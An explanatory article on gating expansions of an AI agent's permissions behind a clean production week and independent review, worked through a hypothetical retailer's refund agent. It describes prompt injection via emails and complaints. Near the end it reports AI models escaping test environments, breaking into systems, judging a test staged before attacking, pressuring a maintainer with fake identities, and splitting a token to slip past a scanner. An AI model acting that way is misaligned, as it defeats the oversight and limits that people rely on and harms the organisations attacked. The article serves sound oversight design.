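# Expanding an AI agent's permissions after a week without safety incidents and an independent review

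## The rule and what each condition is for

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions through tools, for example by running code, sending messages or changing records. Organisations often start an agent with narrow permissions and widen them later. One rule allows this only after the agent has gone seven days in real use without a safety incident, and only once reviewers independent of the team that wants the change have agreed to it. Several similar policies have been published, and the rule takes most of its logic from the way software companies release new versions of their products.

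### Agents and permissions

A chatbot's mistake is bad text, which a person may or may not act on, whereas an agent's mistake can itself be an action. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in text that the model will read. The attack may make a chatbot give a misleading answer, but it can lead an agent with tools to run unauthorised code, leak data or make a change that nobody can reverse. The survey cites a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since patched, through which a specially crafted email could expose sensitive data without the user doing anything.

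A permission is something the agent is both technically able and allowed to do, such as writing to a database or spending money without approval. An agent may be able to do things it isn't allowed to do. In *The CISO's AI Agent Production Approval Checklist*, a guide for chief information security officers, Rozen (2026) warns about agents that engineers describe as "read-only" even though their environment contains write credentials. A single malicious prompt could cause such an agent to change records, and Rozen recommends that the security officer classify it by what it can access.

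Widening permissions is a separate decision from releasing a model. A developer that releases a model has judged it fit for customers to build on, which leaves open whether one retailer's agent should be able to move that retailer's money. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a guide for organisations that adopt agents, says that organisations understand what an agent can do, and that their main difficulty is defining what it should have authority to do in a given workflow. The same agent carries very different risks depending on whether it can export data, write to outsiders or trigger payments. An administrator can also change permissions in a minute without changing the model. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, therefore classes an increase in an agent's autonomy as a high-risk change, along with replacing its model.

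### The rule

The unit of decision is the permission step, one defined increase in permissions that the organisation grants or refuses as a whole. The step may go ahead only if all of these hold:

1. The agent has worked in production for at least seven days with its current permissions. Production means real use, with real users, data and consequences, as opposed to a test environment.
2. No safety-breach incident occurred in that time. A safety-breach incident is an event in which the agent crossed a stated safety or authority limit, or caused harm that the limits were there to prevent.
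3. An independent review has approved the step. The reviewers did not build the agent, do not gain from its expansion and have the power to refuse it.

If *t* is the number of days in production, *n* the number of safety-breach incidents in that time and *r* equals 1 when the reviewers approve, the rule is:

grant the step only if (*t* ≥ 7) and (*n* = 0) and (*r* = 1).

A set of conditions that must all hold, like this one, is a deployment gate. The conditions are joined by "and", so a favourable review cannot make up for an incident, nor can ten days without incidents make up for an unfavourable review. Other designs allow some trade-offs. An AWS pattern, for example, computes a trust score from several dimensions and assigns levels of autonomy based on sustained scores. The words "only if" mean that meeting the conditions permits the organisation to expand the agent's permissions but does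 not require it to.

A hypothetical retailer runs an agent that reads customer records and drafts refunds, handling 2,000 tasks a week. An employee approves every refund before any money moves. The retailer is considering letting the agent issue refunds of up to $200 without approval. If every task in a week ended in one refund at the limit, the agent would pay out $400,000 without an employee's approval. The real figure would be far lower, but this bound gives a rough idea of how much spending authority the agent would gain.

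### What the week contributes

The rule requires a week without safety incidents because testing misses some problems. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter for engineers who run large online services, says that test environments are not identical to production and that tests probably do not cover every scenario. Some defects will reach real users however careful the testing. For agents, the World Economic Forum lists conditions that test environments tend to lack, including tools that fail, incomplete information and users who change their behaviour. OpenAI had to pause internal deployment of a long-running model after failures in actual use, and then built new tests from those failures.

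Suppose the returns database in the retailer's test environment updates instantly, but in the real warehouse a parcel scan takes six hours to reach the database. If a customer writes twice in one afternoon, the agent drafts two refunds for one parcel. Nobody wrote a test for this because nobody on the agent's team knew about the delay.

If the review were kept but the week dropped, the reviewers would read the design documents and the test results, all of which come from a database without the delay, and find nothing wrong. Even diligent and entirely independent reviewers could therefore approve the new permission. The double payments would start on its first day, when employees no longer check refunds under $200. With the week in place, the duplicates would show up as drafts on an employee's screen and cause only some annoyance.

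The zero-incident requirement makes the week a test that the agent can fail. Without it, an agent could breach a limit on all seven days and still meet the condition. The requirement also sets the consequence of failing before any incident occurs. This is useful because, after an incident, a team that has promised the new feature to its managers will usually find a reason why that incident should not count.

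Seven days is harder to defend than the idea of a trial. A week covers every weekday and a weekend, which matters for a shop, but it includes no month-end and, for most of the year, no post-holiday rush of returns. Rozen treats time as "a proxy for coverage" and would judge the trial by coverage instead. By that standard, an agent that used all seven of its tools under realistic load in ten days has given better evidence than one that used only four in three weeks. Likewise, a quiet week in which the refund agent met only simple cases would satisfy the rule but give little evidence that the agent is ready for more permissions.

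### What the review contributes

Reviewers have two jobs, and the first is to look for incidents that nobody recorded. An empty incident log can mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody noticed a problem. PagerDuty, which makes incident-response software, faced the same ambiguity when its engineers used approval records to judge how much an agent could do alone. A code change that passes review without edits may be excellent, or the reviewer may have barely read it, and the approval metric is the same either way.

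The rule makes this worse because, in many companies, the team that wants the expansion will also keep the log, and under a zero-incident condition any incident it logs blocks the expansion. Without lying, the team can make the record less accurate by labelling borderline events "bugs" or "data issues". At the retailer, the agent might have opened the records of customers unrelated to the refund it was handling, which breaches a limit on data access. If the retailer monitors only payments, no alert fires and the count stays at zero. A reviewer who reads a sample of the 2,000 tasks from start to finish has a fair chance of spotting the breach.

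The second job is to check whether the evidence bears on the new permission. The refund agent's clean week is weaker evidence than it looks, because every refund that week went through an employee before any money was paid. The clean record reflects the agent and the employee working together, and the new permission would remove the employee from the process.

Suppose employees rejected 60 of the agent's draft refunds during the week, and 9 of those would have sent less than $200 each to an account that did not belong to the buyer. Because the employees caught all nine, the week has no incidents of misdirected money. Without the review, the retailer would see an empty incident log and expand the agent's permissions. If the agent kept making the mistake at the same rate, about nine misdirected refunds would then go out each week. Reviewers who asked for the rejected drafts would have found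 the problem before the expansion.

They would also have to check how carefully the employees read the drafts. Two thousand tasks a week is 400 per working day, and the World Economic Forum cautions that frequent checkpoints can become routine approvals when there are more than people can review carefully. A low rejection rate may then be due to tired reviewers as much as to good drafts.

Software companies have long had similar reviewers. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* describes launch coordination engineers, who advise developers, product managers and marketing staff impartially, and whose position gives them an incentive to put reliability ahead of other concerns. The rule follows the same reasoning in requiring reviewers who do not gain from the expansion. It also lets them block the expansion rather than only advise on it.

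### Origin in staged software releases

The trial week comes from staged releases, in which engineers give a new version of a program to a small share of users for a limited time before giving it to everyone. Google calls this canarying, after the canaries miners used as an early warning of gas. Engineers compare error rates in the part of the service that receives the change, called the canary, with those in the rest, called the control. They roll the change back if the canary does markedly worse.

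If a faulty version fails on 20% of requests and goes to everyone, 20% of all requests fail. If it goes to only 5% of traffic, 0.20 × 0.05 = 1% of all requests fail, so the engineers learn about the fault with a twentieth as many failures. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation company Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services. This is the company's own estimate for ordinary software, and other defences would still have to address the remaining three quarters.

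Google sets no standard length for a canary. The right length depends on how often a team releases, how much traffic the service receives and how varied the requests are. A short canary can be enough for a busy service with uniform requests, but diverse requests call for a longer one.

The rule differs from a canary release, which tests the new version itself on a small scale alongside a control. The refund agent spends its seven days under the old permission, drafting refunds, so the week never shows how it behaves when issuing them. A true canary would let the agent issue refunds without approval on, say, 5% of its tasks, or 100 a week, and compare those with the other 1,900. A retailer could make that small share a separate permission step. Otherwise the reviewers have to judge whether a clean record of drafting refunds justifies letting the agent issue them, which is the main reason a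 clean week is not enough by itself.

### How far the rule exists in writing

No law, standard or company policy appears to state this exact rule, which expands an agent's permissions only after seven days without a safety incident and an independent review. The closest published practices differ in how long the trial lasts, what triggers the expansion or who does the review.

The closest match is *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. It sorts agents into four levels, from "Intern", which may only observe and report, to "Principal", which acts on its own within a domain. To move up a level, an agent must pass five gates, which cover performance, security testing, business value, incident record and sign-off. The refund agent fits the second level, where a human approves every action, and the alliance gives automated refunds within limits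 as an example of the third. To move from the second level to the third, an agent must spend at least four weeks at the second, be more than 95% accurate and have no critical incidents. This incident condition is looser than the rule's, because a minor breach would not block promotion.

*Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane*, which the alliance released in June 2026, still builds on the four levels. But the alliance offers little evidence that they work. The framework comes with one case, an unnamed healthcare IT team. The team's agent spent two weeks observing and about a month proposing actions, after which staff were accepting more than 95% of its proposals unchanged. The account contains no incident figures, and its author runs a company that helps organisations adopt AI agents.

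The table sets out what each practice would ask before the refund agent could issue refunds on its own.

| Practice | Minimum time | Evidence | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seven-day rule | 7 days in production | Zero safety-breach incidents | Independent reviewers |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 4 weeks at the level below | Zero critical incidents, plus accuracy and security tests | Technical owner, security team and business owner |
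| World Economic Forum | No fixed period | New evidence that meets thresholds the organisation has set | Accountable risk owner, with other sign-offs as needed |
| Rozen | 2 to 3 weeks for an agent with write access | A record of normal behaviour that covers every tool | Chief information security officer |
| AWS | None named for this class of change | Automated validation | Several people, including technical lead and business owner |

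Rozen, who runs a security company and has a commercial interest in monitoring, sets a minimum of one week for the least risky agents, those that only read or summarise. That week comes before the agent goes live, and he does not require it to be free of incidents. For an agent that can write to company systems, he asks for at least two weeks.

None of the four practices requires approvers to have nothing to gain from the expansion. Under the Cloud Security Alliance scheme, the technical owner and business owner who sign probably want the expansion, although the security team, which also signs, may be more detached. The seven-day rule is stricter about this but more lenient on time. The refund agent would wait one week instead of the four the alliance requires, so the rule relies more on the reviewers.

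## Choosing the permission steps and what restarts the clock

The rule grants or refuses one permission step at a time, so the size of the step matters as much as the length of the trial. If a retailer treats "handling refunds" as one step, its agent can go from drafting refunds to full control of payments after one week and one review. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) advises organisations to deploy agents incrementally and limit them to low-risk tasks. An organisation that follows this advice still has to decide what counts as one increment and whether changing the agent's configuration restarts the seven days. The configuration is the exact combination of model version, instructions, tools, memory and safeguards under observation.

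### Dividing an agent's powers

Most published schemes first let the agent read data, then propose actions, then make changes that someone can undo, and finally make changes that are hard to undo. The refund agent already reads customer records and proposes refunds. If it corrected the delivery address on an order, an employee could change it back. A refund to the wrong bank account is much harder to reverse, because the retailer has to recover the money from someone who may not want to return it.

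Lenny Zeltser's article for SANS, a cyber-security training organisation, divides actions into five classes: read, write, send, spend and delete. His Security Autonomy Matrix is a table with one row for each workflow in which an agent's mistakes could be costly or hard to reverse. A security team uses it to record how independently the agent may perform each class of action. At the Manual level, a person does all the work. At Advisory, the AI only recommends. At Supervised, a person approves each action before it takes effect. At Conditional, the AI acts within set limits and people handle exceptions. At Independent, people only audit afterwards.

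Zeltser considers the move from Supervised to Conditional the biggest jump in authority, because that is when the agent first acts without someone approving each action. The retailer is considering this move for spending, and since each class has its own level, it can make the move without also letting the agent delete orders.

Zeltser would let an agent act alone only when people can reverse a mistake before the damage spreads. That depends on how quickly they can undo the action, how many customers or systems one mistake can affect, how much money or data is at stake, and how fast the harm occurs. For example, if a fault repeats a wrong $20 refund 300 times overnight, the retailer loses $6,000 before anyone arrives at work.

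An organisation should check whether an action can be reversed in the actual system instead of inferring this from the kind of action. In August 2026 ASD described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list while carrying out its user's request. The agent could not undo the removal, even though removing a name from a list sounds easy to reverse. An organisation can sometimes make an action reversible and then allow it earlier. Zeltser suggests that an agent that removes phishing emails should move them to a recoverable quarantine instead of deleting them. The retailer could also hold each refund for 24 hours before sending the money.

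Reviewers also have to consider each step together with the permissions the agent already holds. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) adopts a rule of thumb from the developer Simon Willison and from Meta that serious harm typically requires an agent that reads untrusted content, can reach sensitive data or privileged actions, and can communicate externally or change something. The refund agent already meets the first two conditions because it reads customers' messages and their records. Permission to issue refunds would meet the third, and a fraudster could then hide instructions in a complaint to try to make the agent pay.

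### Two published ladders

Podala Narasimha writes about agents that operate Kubernetes, software for running programs across many computers. The paper's permission steps depend on both the kind of action and where the agent performs it. In the table below, "staging" means a copy of the production system used for testing.

| Kind of action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
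| Propose a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews the proposal |
| Make a change | Automatic | People receive a notification | Needs approval |
| Delete | Needs approval | Needs approval | Forbidden |

This arrangement lets an agent practice an action where mistakes do little harm. The retailer could do this by letting the agent issue pretend refunds in the test environment, although duplicates caused by slow parcel scans would not appear there.

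The second ladder comes from *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*, a FedScoop opinion article by Gleb Tsipursky, a consultant who helps organisations adopt AI. He proposes three levels for US federal agencies, which have not adopted them. Advisory systems read approved information and propose actions, which a person carries out. Bounded agents take reversible actions in tightly restricted environments, with short-lived credentials and full logs. Consequential agents may run code in production, alter important records or make decisions with legal or financial effects. Before granting that level, an agency would need an independent evaluation, strong isolation, continuous monitoring, a quick way to revoke credentials and a tested incident response plan. Tsipursky would also require an "authority statement" for every agent, listing what it can reach and what it can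 do without approval.

Neither ladder fits the refund agent well. In the Kubernetes table, a refund is a change in production and needs approval whatever the amount. Podala Narasimha suggests expanding autonomy for one class of action at a time "as evidence accumulates", but doesn't say how much evidence is enough. On Tsipursky's ladder, an unapproved refund probably belongs at the top level because it has financial consequences, so refunds of $20 and $20,000 would need the same safeguards. The retailer could use the Kubernetes table to decide where to try an action and Tsipursky's ladder to decide what to have ready beforehand. It would still have to choose its own amounts and trial periods without results to guide it, because both ladders are proposals without measurements.

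A narrower step is easier to judge. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing system whose agent can read and edit files in the user's own directories without approval, but needs approval to write elsewhere or submit a job. The developers would let the agent resubmit a repaired job unattended only with evidence that it can do so reliably without human correction. Because this step covers one action in one situation, they can collect evidence about that specific case.

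### The transfer problem

Evidence from drafting refunds may not carry over to issuing them, even if the model and its tools stay the same, because issuing a refund has different consequences. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) includes the move from "draft to send" among the changes that can make an earlier authorisation out of date.

The refund agent would lose the employee's check and also start dealing with the payment system. A payment can time out halfway through, and drafting refunds doesn't test whether the agent pays twice when it receives no confirmation. Customers may also change their behaviour. Fraudsters who learn that refunds under $200 go out unchecked have a reason to submit claims for $190. Zhang and Zhang point out that evidence of competence does not establish that an agent resists manipulation.

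*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) limits the problem by granting autonomy separately for each skill, so a good record in answering emails cannot justify permission to make payments. An agent advances only if the share of its outputs that people correct is low enough, that share is lower than it was three evaluation windows earlier, and a person authorises the change. But the corrections that qualify an agent to work independently all come from drafts that people checked, so they still don't show how it performs when it acts without that check. The paper's small pilot scored the quality of outputs and did not follow any agent after promotion. The formula would also block an agent with a flawless record, because a correction rate of zero cannot fall.

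Small steps leave less to infer. Raising the refund limit from $25 to $75 changes only the amount, although larger claims may attract different fraud. The first live step will always rest on weaker evidence, but a low initial limit reduces the possible loss. If the retailer allows refunds of up to $25 and no more than $1,000 a day, the agent can pay out at most $7,000 in its first week, compared with the $400,000 bound for the original proposal.

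### Shadow running

Shadow running produces evidence about a new action before the agent can perform it. The agent receives real tasks and chooses what to do, but its choices have no effect. At the retailer, engineers would replace the payment tool with a stand-in that records each attempted refund without paying it. An employee would handle the same case without seeing the agent's choice. This tests the agent better than ordinary drafting, where an employee who sees a draft refund of $60 may accept the figure without working it out. If the agent and employees disagreed on 24 of 600 cases, reviewers could read all 24 and decide who was right.

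tianpan.co's *Shadow to Autopilot*, an engineering blog post, recommends judging a shadow run by coverage, as Rozen does for trials. It describes a financial platform that discovered during a shadow run that its software was silently corrupting the input for 18% of transactions. In another case from the post, a company let an agent suggest which transactions to approve. Three weeks later it found that the agent was approving too few from non-English-speaking users, because nobody had compared results by customer group.

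The post names neither company, so these accounts are hard to check. But the arithmetic behind the warning is sound. If an agent performs 20% worse for a group that makes up 10% of cases, the overall figure falls by only about 2%, which a team could easily mistake for noise.

A shadow run doesn't show what happens after the agent acts. The stand-in never declines a card or times out unless engineers program it to. No customer receives the wrong amount and complains, and no fraudster learns that a trick works. The agent's later decisions are also slightly unrealistic, because the records it reads next show the employee's refund, not the agent's. The retailer can only get this evidence from a small live step, such as a canary, though a shadow run beforehand would remove the more obvious errors.

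### Changes that restart the seven days

If the retailer replaces the model at the end of day five, the new model will have run for only two days by the end of the week. Whether the first five days still count depends on how much of an agent's behaviour stays the same when its model changes.

In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this with three openly available models. They gave each model the same description of a rule-abiding assistant and the same memories of having resisted pressure. Each agent first stated how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then made a decision in a workplace scenario, then faced a challenge to that decision. The researchers also reran each agent unchanged to measure chance variation.

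Across 5,760 runs in 12 regulated fields, swapping models changed compliance significantly in some cases but not in others. Every model had reported full compliance beforehand, so asking the agents would not have revealed these differences. The shared description and memories greatly improved one model's compliance but barely affected the other two. These swaps crossed model families, which is a bigger change than a routine update from one provider, but the retailer still can't know in advance whether its own swap is harmless.

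A provider may also change a hosted model without notice. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual experiment in which a database function passed every test with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, then failed a test for safe encoding the next day. The paper suggests an unannounced infrastructure change as the cause, but a model's outputs also vary by chance, and one failure is not enough to tell which explanation is right. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends keeping the model version fixed where possible, logging it with every decision and replaying recorded cases at each update.

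Memory is awkward because it can change with every task. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found in *Your Agent May Misevolve* that safety behaviour can degrade as agents accumulate memories. Old memories can also affect a new model. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) describes experiments in which a model that inherited the history of a much smaller one began to reason more like it and verified its work almost as little. The retailer should therefore test a new model with the memory it will use.

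If every new memory restarted the clock, an agent with memory would never complete seven days. Zhang and Zhang suggest asking whether the changed component can influence an action the authorisation covers. Under that test, the retailer could let the agent keep notes on its current case during the week but freeze any general lessons the agent applies to all customers.

Some designs require a full restart for any new model version. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending the agent immediately, discarding its record of normal behaviour and revalidating it, with no waivers for the top two tiers of agents. The argument for this is that nobody can reliably predict which changes matter, and a team that wants the expansion will tend to call its changes minor. The drawback is that a team that adjusts the agent's instructions every few days will never finish a trial, and may start to postpone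 security fixes or stop reporting small edits.

AWS sorts changes by risk instead. Minor wording edits need only automated tests. Individual new tools and structural changes to instructions also need a colleague's review. New models, new categories of tool and changes to safeguards need approval from several people. AWS uses this sorting to decide who approves a change, but a team can also use it to decide which changes restart the clock.

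A partial restart needs some measure of what changed. *RADE* (2026) proposes replaying a fixed set of requests through both versions and calculating

*D* = Pr[*g*₁(*x*) ≠ *g*₂(*x*)],

where *g*₁(*x*) and *g*₂(*x*) are the kinds of outcome that the old and new versions choose for request *x*, such as answering it or passing it to a person. If 15 of 500 replayed refund cases change, *D* is 0.03, and the new version would probably treat about 60 of the 2,000 weekly tasks differently. A change may be an improvement, so someone has to read the 15 cases. The measure also misses changes within one kind of outcome. If both versions draft a refund but the amount rises from $40 to $140, *D* stays the same, so the retailer should compare amounts separately.

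The retailer might combine these approaches as follows.

| Change | What restarts |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | The full seven days |
| New tool | The full seven days if the tool can move money, alter records or contact outsiders; otherwise only the tasks that use it |
| Rewritten instructions | The full seven days if they affect refund decisions; for wording corrections, a replay of recorded cases |
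| Changed memory | The full seven days for new general lessons; nothing for notes on a single case |
| New user group | Seven days for that group only, with an employee approving its refunds |
| Changed limits or safeguards | The full seven days |

A restart delays the next step, but the retailer must also decide whether the agent keeps its current permissions. Zeltser considers a significant change of model a reason to reopen that decision, because the agent earned its autonomy under the previous model. For payments, the retailer would be prudent to require the employee's approval again until the new model has passed the replay.

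Restart rules work only for changes that someone notices, so Zeltser's cheat sheet, *Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents*, also gives every grant an expiry date. On that date, any level above Supervised drops back to Supervised until a named person renews it. This would eventually catch an unannounced model change or a gradual shift in the retailer's customers.

### Enforcing limits outside the agent

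A $25 limit written only in the agent's instructions works as long as the model follows them. Podala Narasimha's design assumes that an attacker already controls the agent, and places a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway checks the details of each request as well as the name of the tool. For example, changing the number of running copies of a program is routine, but setting it to zero shuts the program down. If someone has misconfigured the gateway, a second check in Kubernetes blocks that shutdown request.

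For refunds, the payment service should check the amount, the recipient and the day's total, and refuse anything outside the limits. The agent should hold no other credentials that can move money. Zeltser's cheat sheet advises testing such limits. Before the week begins, an engineer could try to issue a $26 refund with the agent's credentials.

Zhang and Zhang express the guarantee in terms of sets. A person fixes a ceiling *B*, the set of all effects the agent may ever have under the authorisation. The permissions active at a given time, *P*, are whatever the system proposes, cut down to the part that lies inside *B*. An external monitor admits a request only if it falls within *P*. Provided that every action passes through the monitor and has no effects beyond those in the request,

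effects ⊆ request ⊆ *P* ⊆ *B*.

A good record can therefore activate more permissions below the ceiling, but only a person can raise it. As in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), the agent may request more authority but may not decide whether its record is sufficient. The guarantee limits only the size of the harm, since forty unjustified $25 refunds would all fall within the limits.

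People disagree about how far such limits can replace human approval. MeriTalk (2026) reported that, at a US government technology event in October 2026, a Customs and Border Protection official said a human must always be in the loop. An Agriculture Department official there doubted that agencies had the staff for this and preferred restricted privileges with continuous monitoring. The retailer's low limits are a compromise between these positions, because employees still approve the refunds that could cost the most.

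### Steps for the refund agent

The retailer could divide its original proposal into three steps, with a shadow run first. The amounts are illustrative.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Daily total | Most it could pay out in a week without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current permission | Draft refunds for an employee to approve | None | $0 |
| Shadow run | Choose refunds using the stand-in payment tool | None | $0 |
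| Step 1 | Issue refunds of up to $25 | $1,000 | $7,000 |
| Step 2 | Issue refunds of up to $75 | $3,000 | $21,000 |
| Step 3 | Issue refunds of up to $200 | $6,000 | $42,000 |

At every step, the payment service sends money only to the customer's original payment method, after a 24-hour hold. The hold is longer than the six-hour delay in parcel scans, so employees would have time to find and cancel a duplicate refund. Removing the hold would be a separate permission step, because it would make payments harder to reverse. Refunds above $200, payments to new bank accounts and record deletions always need approval.

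The shadow run gives the agent no new power and can take place on some of the tasks during the drafting week. Before each numbered step, the agent needs seven clean days at the previous stage and a separate review. It would reach the $200 limit after at least 21 days plus the time for three reviews, instead of after seven days and one review.

The retailer should also check how many refunds fall under each limit. If only 40 a week are for $25 or less, reviewers would have just 40 payments to examine from the first live week, so the retailer might do better to extend that step or start with a slightly higher limit.

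## Deciding what counts as a safety-breach incident

The agent fails the week if it has a single safety-breach incident, so the result can depend on how the team defines an incident. The agent could read strangers' records every day and still pass if the retailer counted only refunds that cost a customer money. But if the retailer counted every wrong figure in a draft, an agent handling 2,000 tasks a week would probably never pass. The retailer has to settle the definition before the seven days begin, when nobody knows which events it will have to cover.

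### Four questions about an event

Whoever classifies an event can work through these questions in order:

1. Which stated limit did the agent cross, if any?
2. Did the agent complete the action, or did a safeguard stop it?
3. What harm followed, and what harm could have followed?
4. Did the agent, a user, an attacker or a misconfiguration contribute?

Limits come before harm because logs usually show within minutes whether the agent crossed one, whereas harm may take weeks to appear and partly depends on luck. This works only if the limits are in writing. For the first live step, in which the agent issues refunds of up to $25, the retailer might require the agent to:

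- open only the records of the customer whose case it is handling
- pay no more than $25 on one case, and no more than $1,000 a day, without approval
- pay only to the original payment method, and only once for each item
- leave its own safeguards, logs and credentials alone.

The limits apply even where the agent's credentials allow more, so an agent that uses leftover write access to change an order has exceeded its authority. If a fraudster collects forty unjustified $25 refunds in a day, the loss counts as an incident even if no listed limit was broken, because the limits exist to prevent that kind of harm.

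An attempted action should count as completed unless a safeguard designed to stop it did so. Suppose the agent tries to send a refund to the wrong account, but the payment fails because the bank's server is down. Nothing in the retailer's system would stop the next misdirected refund, so the retailer should count this one as completed.

The classifier records how much money was involved, how many people were involved, and whether anyone can undo the damage. Possible harm is easiest to estimate by assuming the agent already has the permission the team is requesting. For example, a rejected draft that would have sent $180 to a stranger caused no actual harm, but its possible harm under a $200 limit is $180.

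The answer to the fourth question determines what the retailer has to repair, but it shouldn't decide whether the event counts as an incident. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. The prompts said that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it on. Forrester's *Four AI Escapes Just Redefined "Responsible AI"* argues that the models did what they were told. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) reports that one model had reasoned that its action would be a real attack if it was on the real internet, then concluded that the environment was staged and went ahead. The misconfiguration and the model's judgement both contributed, and people may never agree on which mattered more. A retailer that waited for agreement before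 counting an incident could wait for months.

A breach should count as an incident even when an attacker caused it. If a customer hides instructions in a complaint and the retailer's agent obeys them by opening other people's records, the customer is to blame. The retailer still needs to know that the agent obeyed, because an agent that reads complaints will meet such messages again.

### Errors and near misses

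An ordinary error is a mistake within the limits, such as misreading a delivery date or drafting a $45 refund for a $40 kettle. These errors belong in the accuracy figures, which reviewers also read. Small overpayments are harder to classify once the agent pays refunds itself. Employees make them too, so the retailer could set a tolerance in advance, for example $50 a week in total, and treat anything beyond it as harm.

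A near miss is an attempted breach that a safeguard stopped, or a breach that caused no harm. A harmless breach still counts as an incident, because the agent crossed a limit. If the agent opens 40 strangers' records and does nothing with them, the week doesn't count as incident-free. It is less clear whether an attempt that a safeguard stopped should also count as an incident.

### Legal and official definitions

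The retailer could borrow a legal definition, but legislators wrote most of these definitions to decide which grave events must be reported to a government.

The EU's AI Act uses the term "serious incident". DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, reports that industry has criticised many of the words in the term's definition as vague. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

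New York started with a broader definition. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, defined a "safety incident" to include unrequested behaviour by a model and the critical failure of controls, if either showed an increased risk of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Legislators replaced this definition before it took effect. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's definition. It applies from January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

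In its article *Name it to tame it*, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, calls an event that causes harm an "AI incident" and one that could cause harm an "AI hazard".

| Definition | Operative words | Must harm occur first? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: serious incident | "directly or indirectly leads to" death, other serious harm or an infringement of rights obligations | Yes, although an infringement of rights obligations is enough |
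| California SB 53: critical safety incident | "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", among others | In three of four categories |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 text: safety incident | "behavior other than at the request of a user", among others | No, but the event must show an increased risk of critical harm |
| New York RAISE Act, amended: critical safety incident | As in California | In three of four categories |
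| OECD: AI incident | "directly or indirectly leads to" one of the listed harms | Yes |
| OECD: AI hazard | "potentially harmful" | No |

The OECD's definition of a hazard is the closest fit for a permission gate, but it is too broad to use alone because almost any agent with access to money could cause harm. The EU AI Act's fundamental-rights category might cover an agent that opens strangers' records, since data protection is a fundamental right in EU law. But the Act's reporting duty applies only to providers of systems it classes as high-risk, and a refund agent is probably not in that class.

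The other thresholds are far higher than any harm the refund agent could cause. One of California's categories is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Even at $42,000 a week, the highest total in the retailer's plan, the agent would take more than 450 years to pay out $1 billion.

Even a serious breach by a frontier developer's agents can fall below these thresholds. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A state emergency official told a hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet. A spokesperson for his office said the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. OpenAI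 has since asked California to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

A state has some reason to set a high bar, because officials have to read each report and companies have to prepare it. At a permission gate, a false alarm delays the retailer by a few days, but a missed incident can lead it to give more power to an agent that has just misused the power it had. The retailer also runs the trial to learn about problems before they do serious harm, so a definition that requires serious harm would defeat that purpose.

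*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) identifies another problem with the legal definition. The definition's only category that doesn't require harm covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer's controls in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Establishing this usually requires an investigation, which is what the report is supposed to prompt. A permission gate should instead depend on facts available immediately, such as whose records the agent opened, and not on the agent's motives, which can be investigated later.

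### Whether blocked attempts should count

The argument for counting blocked attempts is that they show what the agent tends to do when nothing stops it. This matters because a permission step often removes a safeguard, such as the employee's check. Blocked attempts can also be serious in themselves. Of the 2026 cases it examined, IST was most concerned by one from testing by the UK AI Security Institute, in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and the UK institute reported no evidence of harm. IST ranked this case above the Hugging Face break-in, in which the agents succeeded.

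Smaller events can also be early warnings. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Because some of those signs were completed breaches, they are better evidence for recording small events than for failing an agent for every blocked attempt.

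But counting blocked attempts may penalise good monitoring. Suppose two shops run the same agent, and each week it requests nine refunds above the limit. Both shops' payment services refuse all nine, but only one records the refusals. If blocked attempts count as incidents, the shop with the record has to wait while the other expands its agent's permissions. Engineers at the shop that has to wait then have a reason to stop recording refusals. Arnold and Llerena describe a similar incentive in reporting laws. If a company has to report only what a risk assessment finds, and no law sets a minimum standard for the assessment, the company gains by doing a weak one.

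A reasonable compromise is to record every blocked attempt and look at what the agent did next. An agent that asks for $31, is refused and passes the case to an employee has made a mistake that the system handled as intended. An agent that tries to get round the refusal is much more worrying. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it after detecting an access token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them while its program was running, so that the scanner would never see the whole token, and it stated openly that this was its purpose. An agent that behaves this way should fail the week even if a second safeguard stops it.

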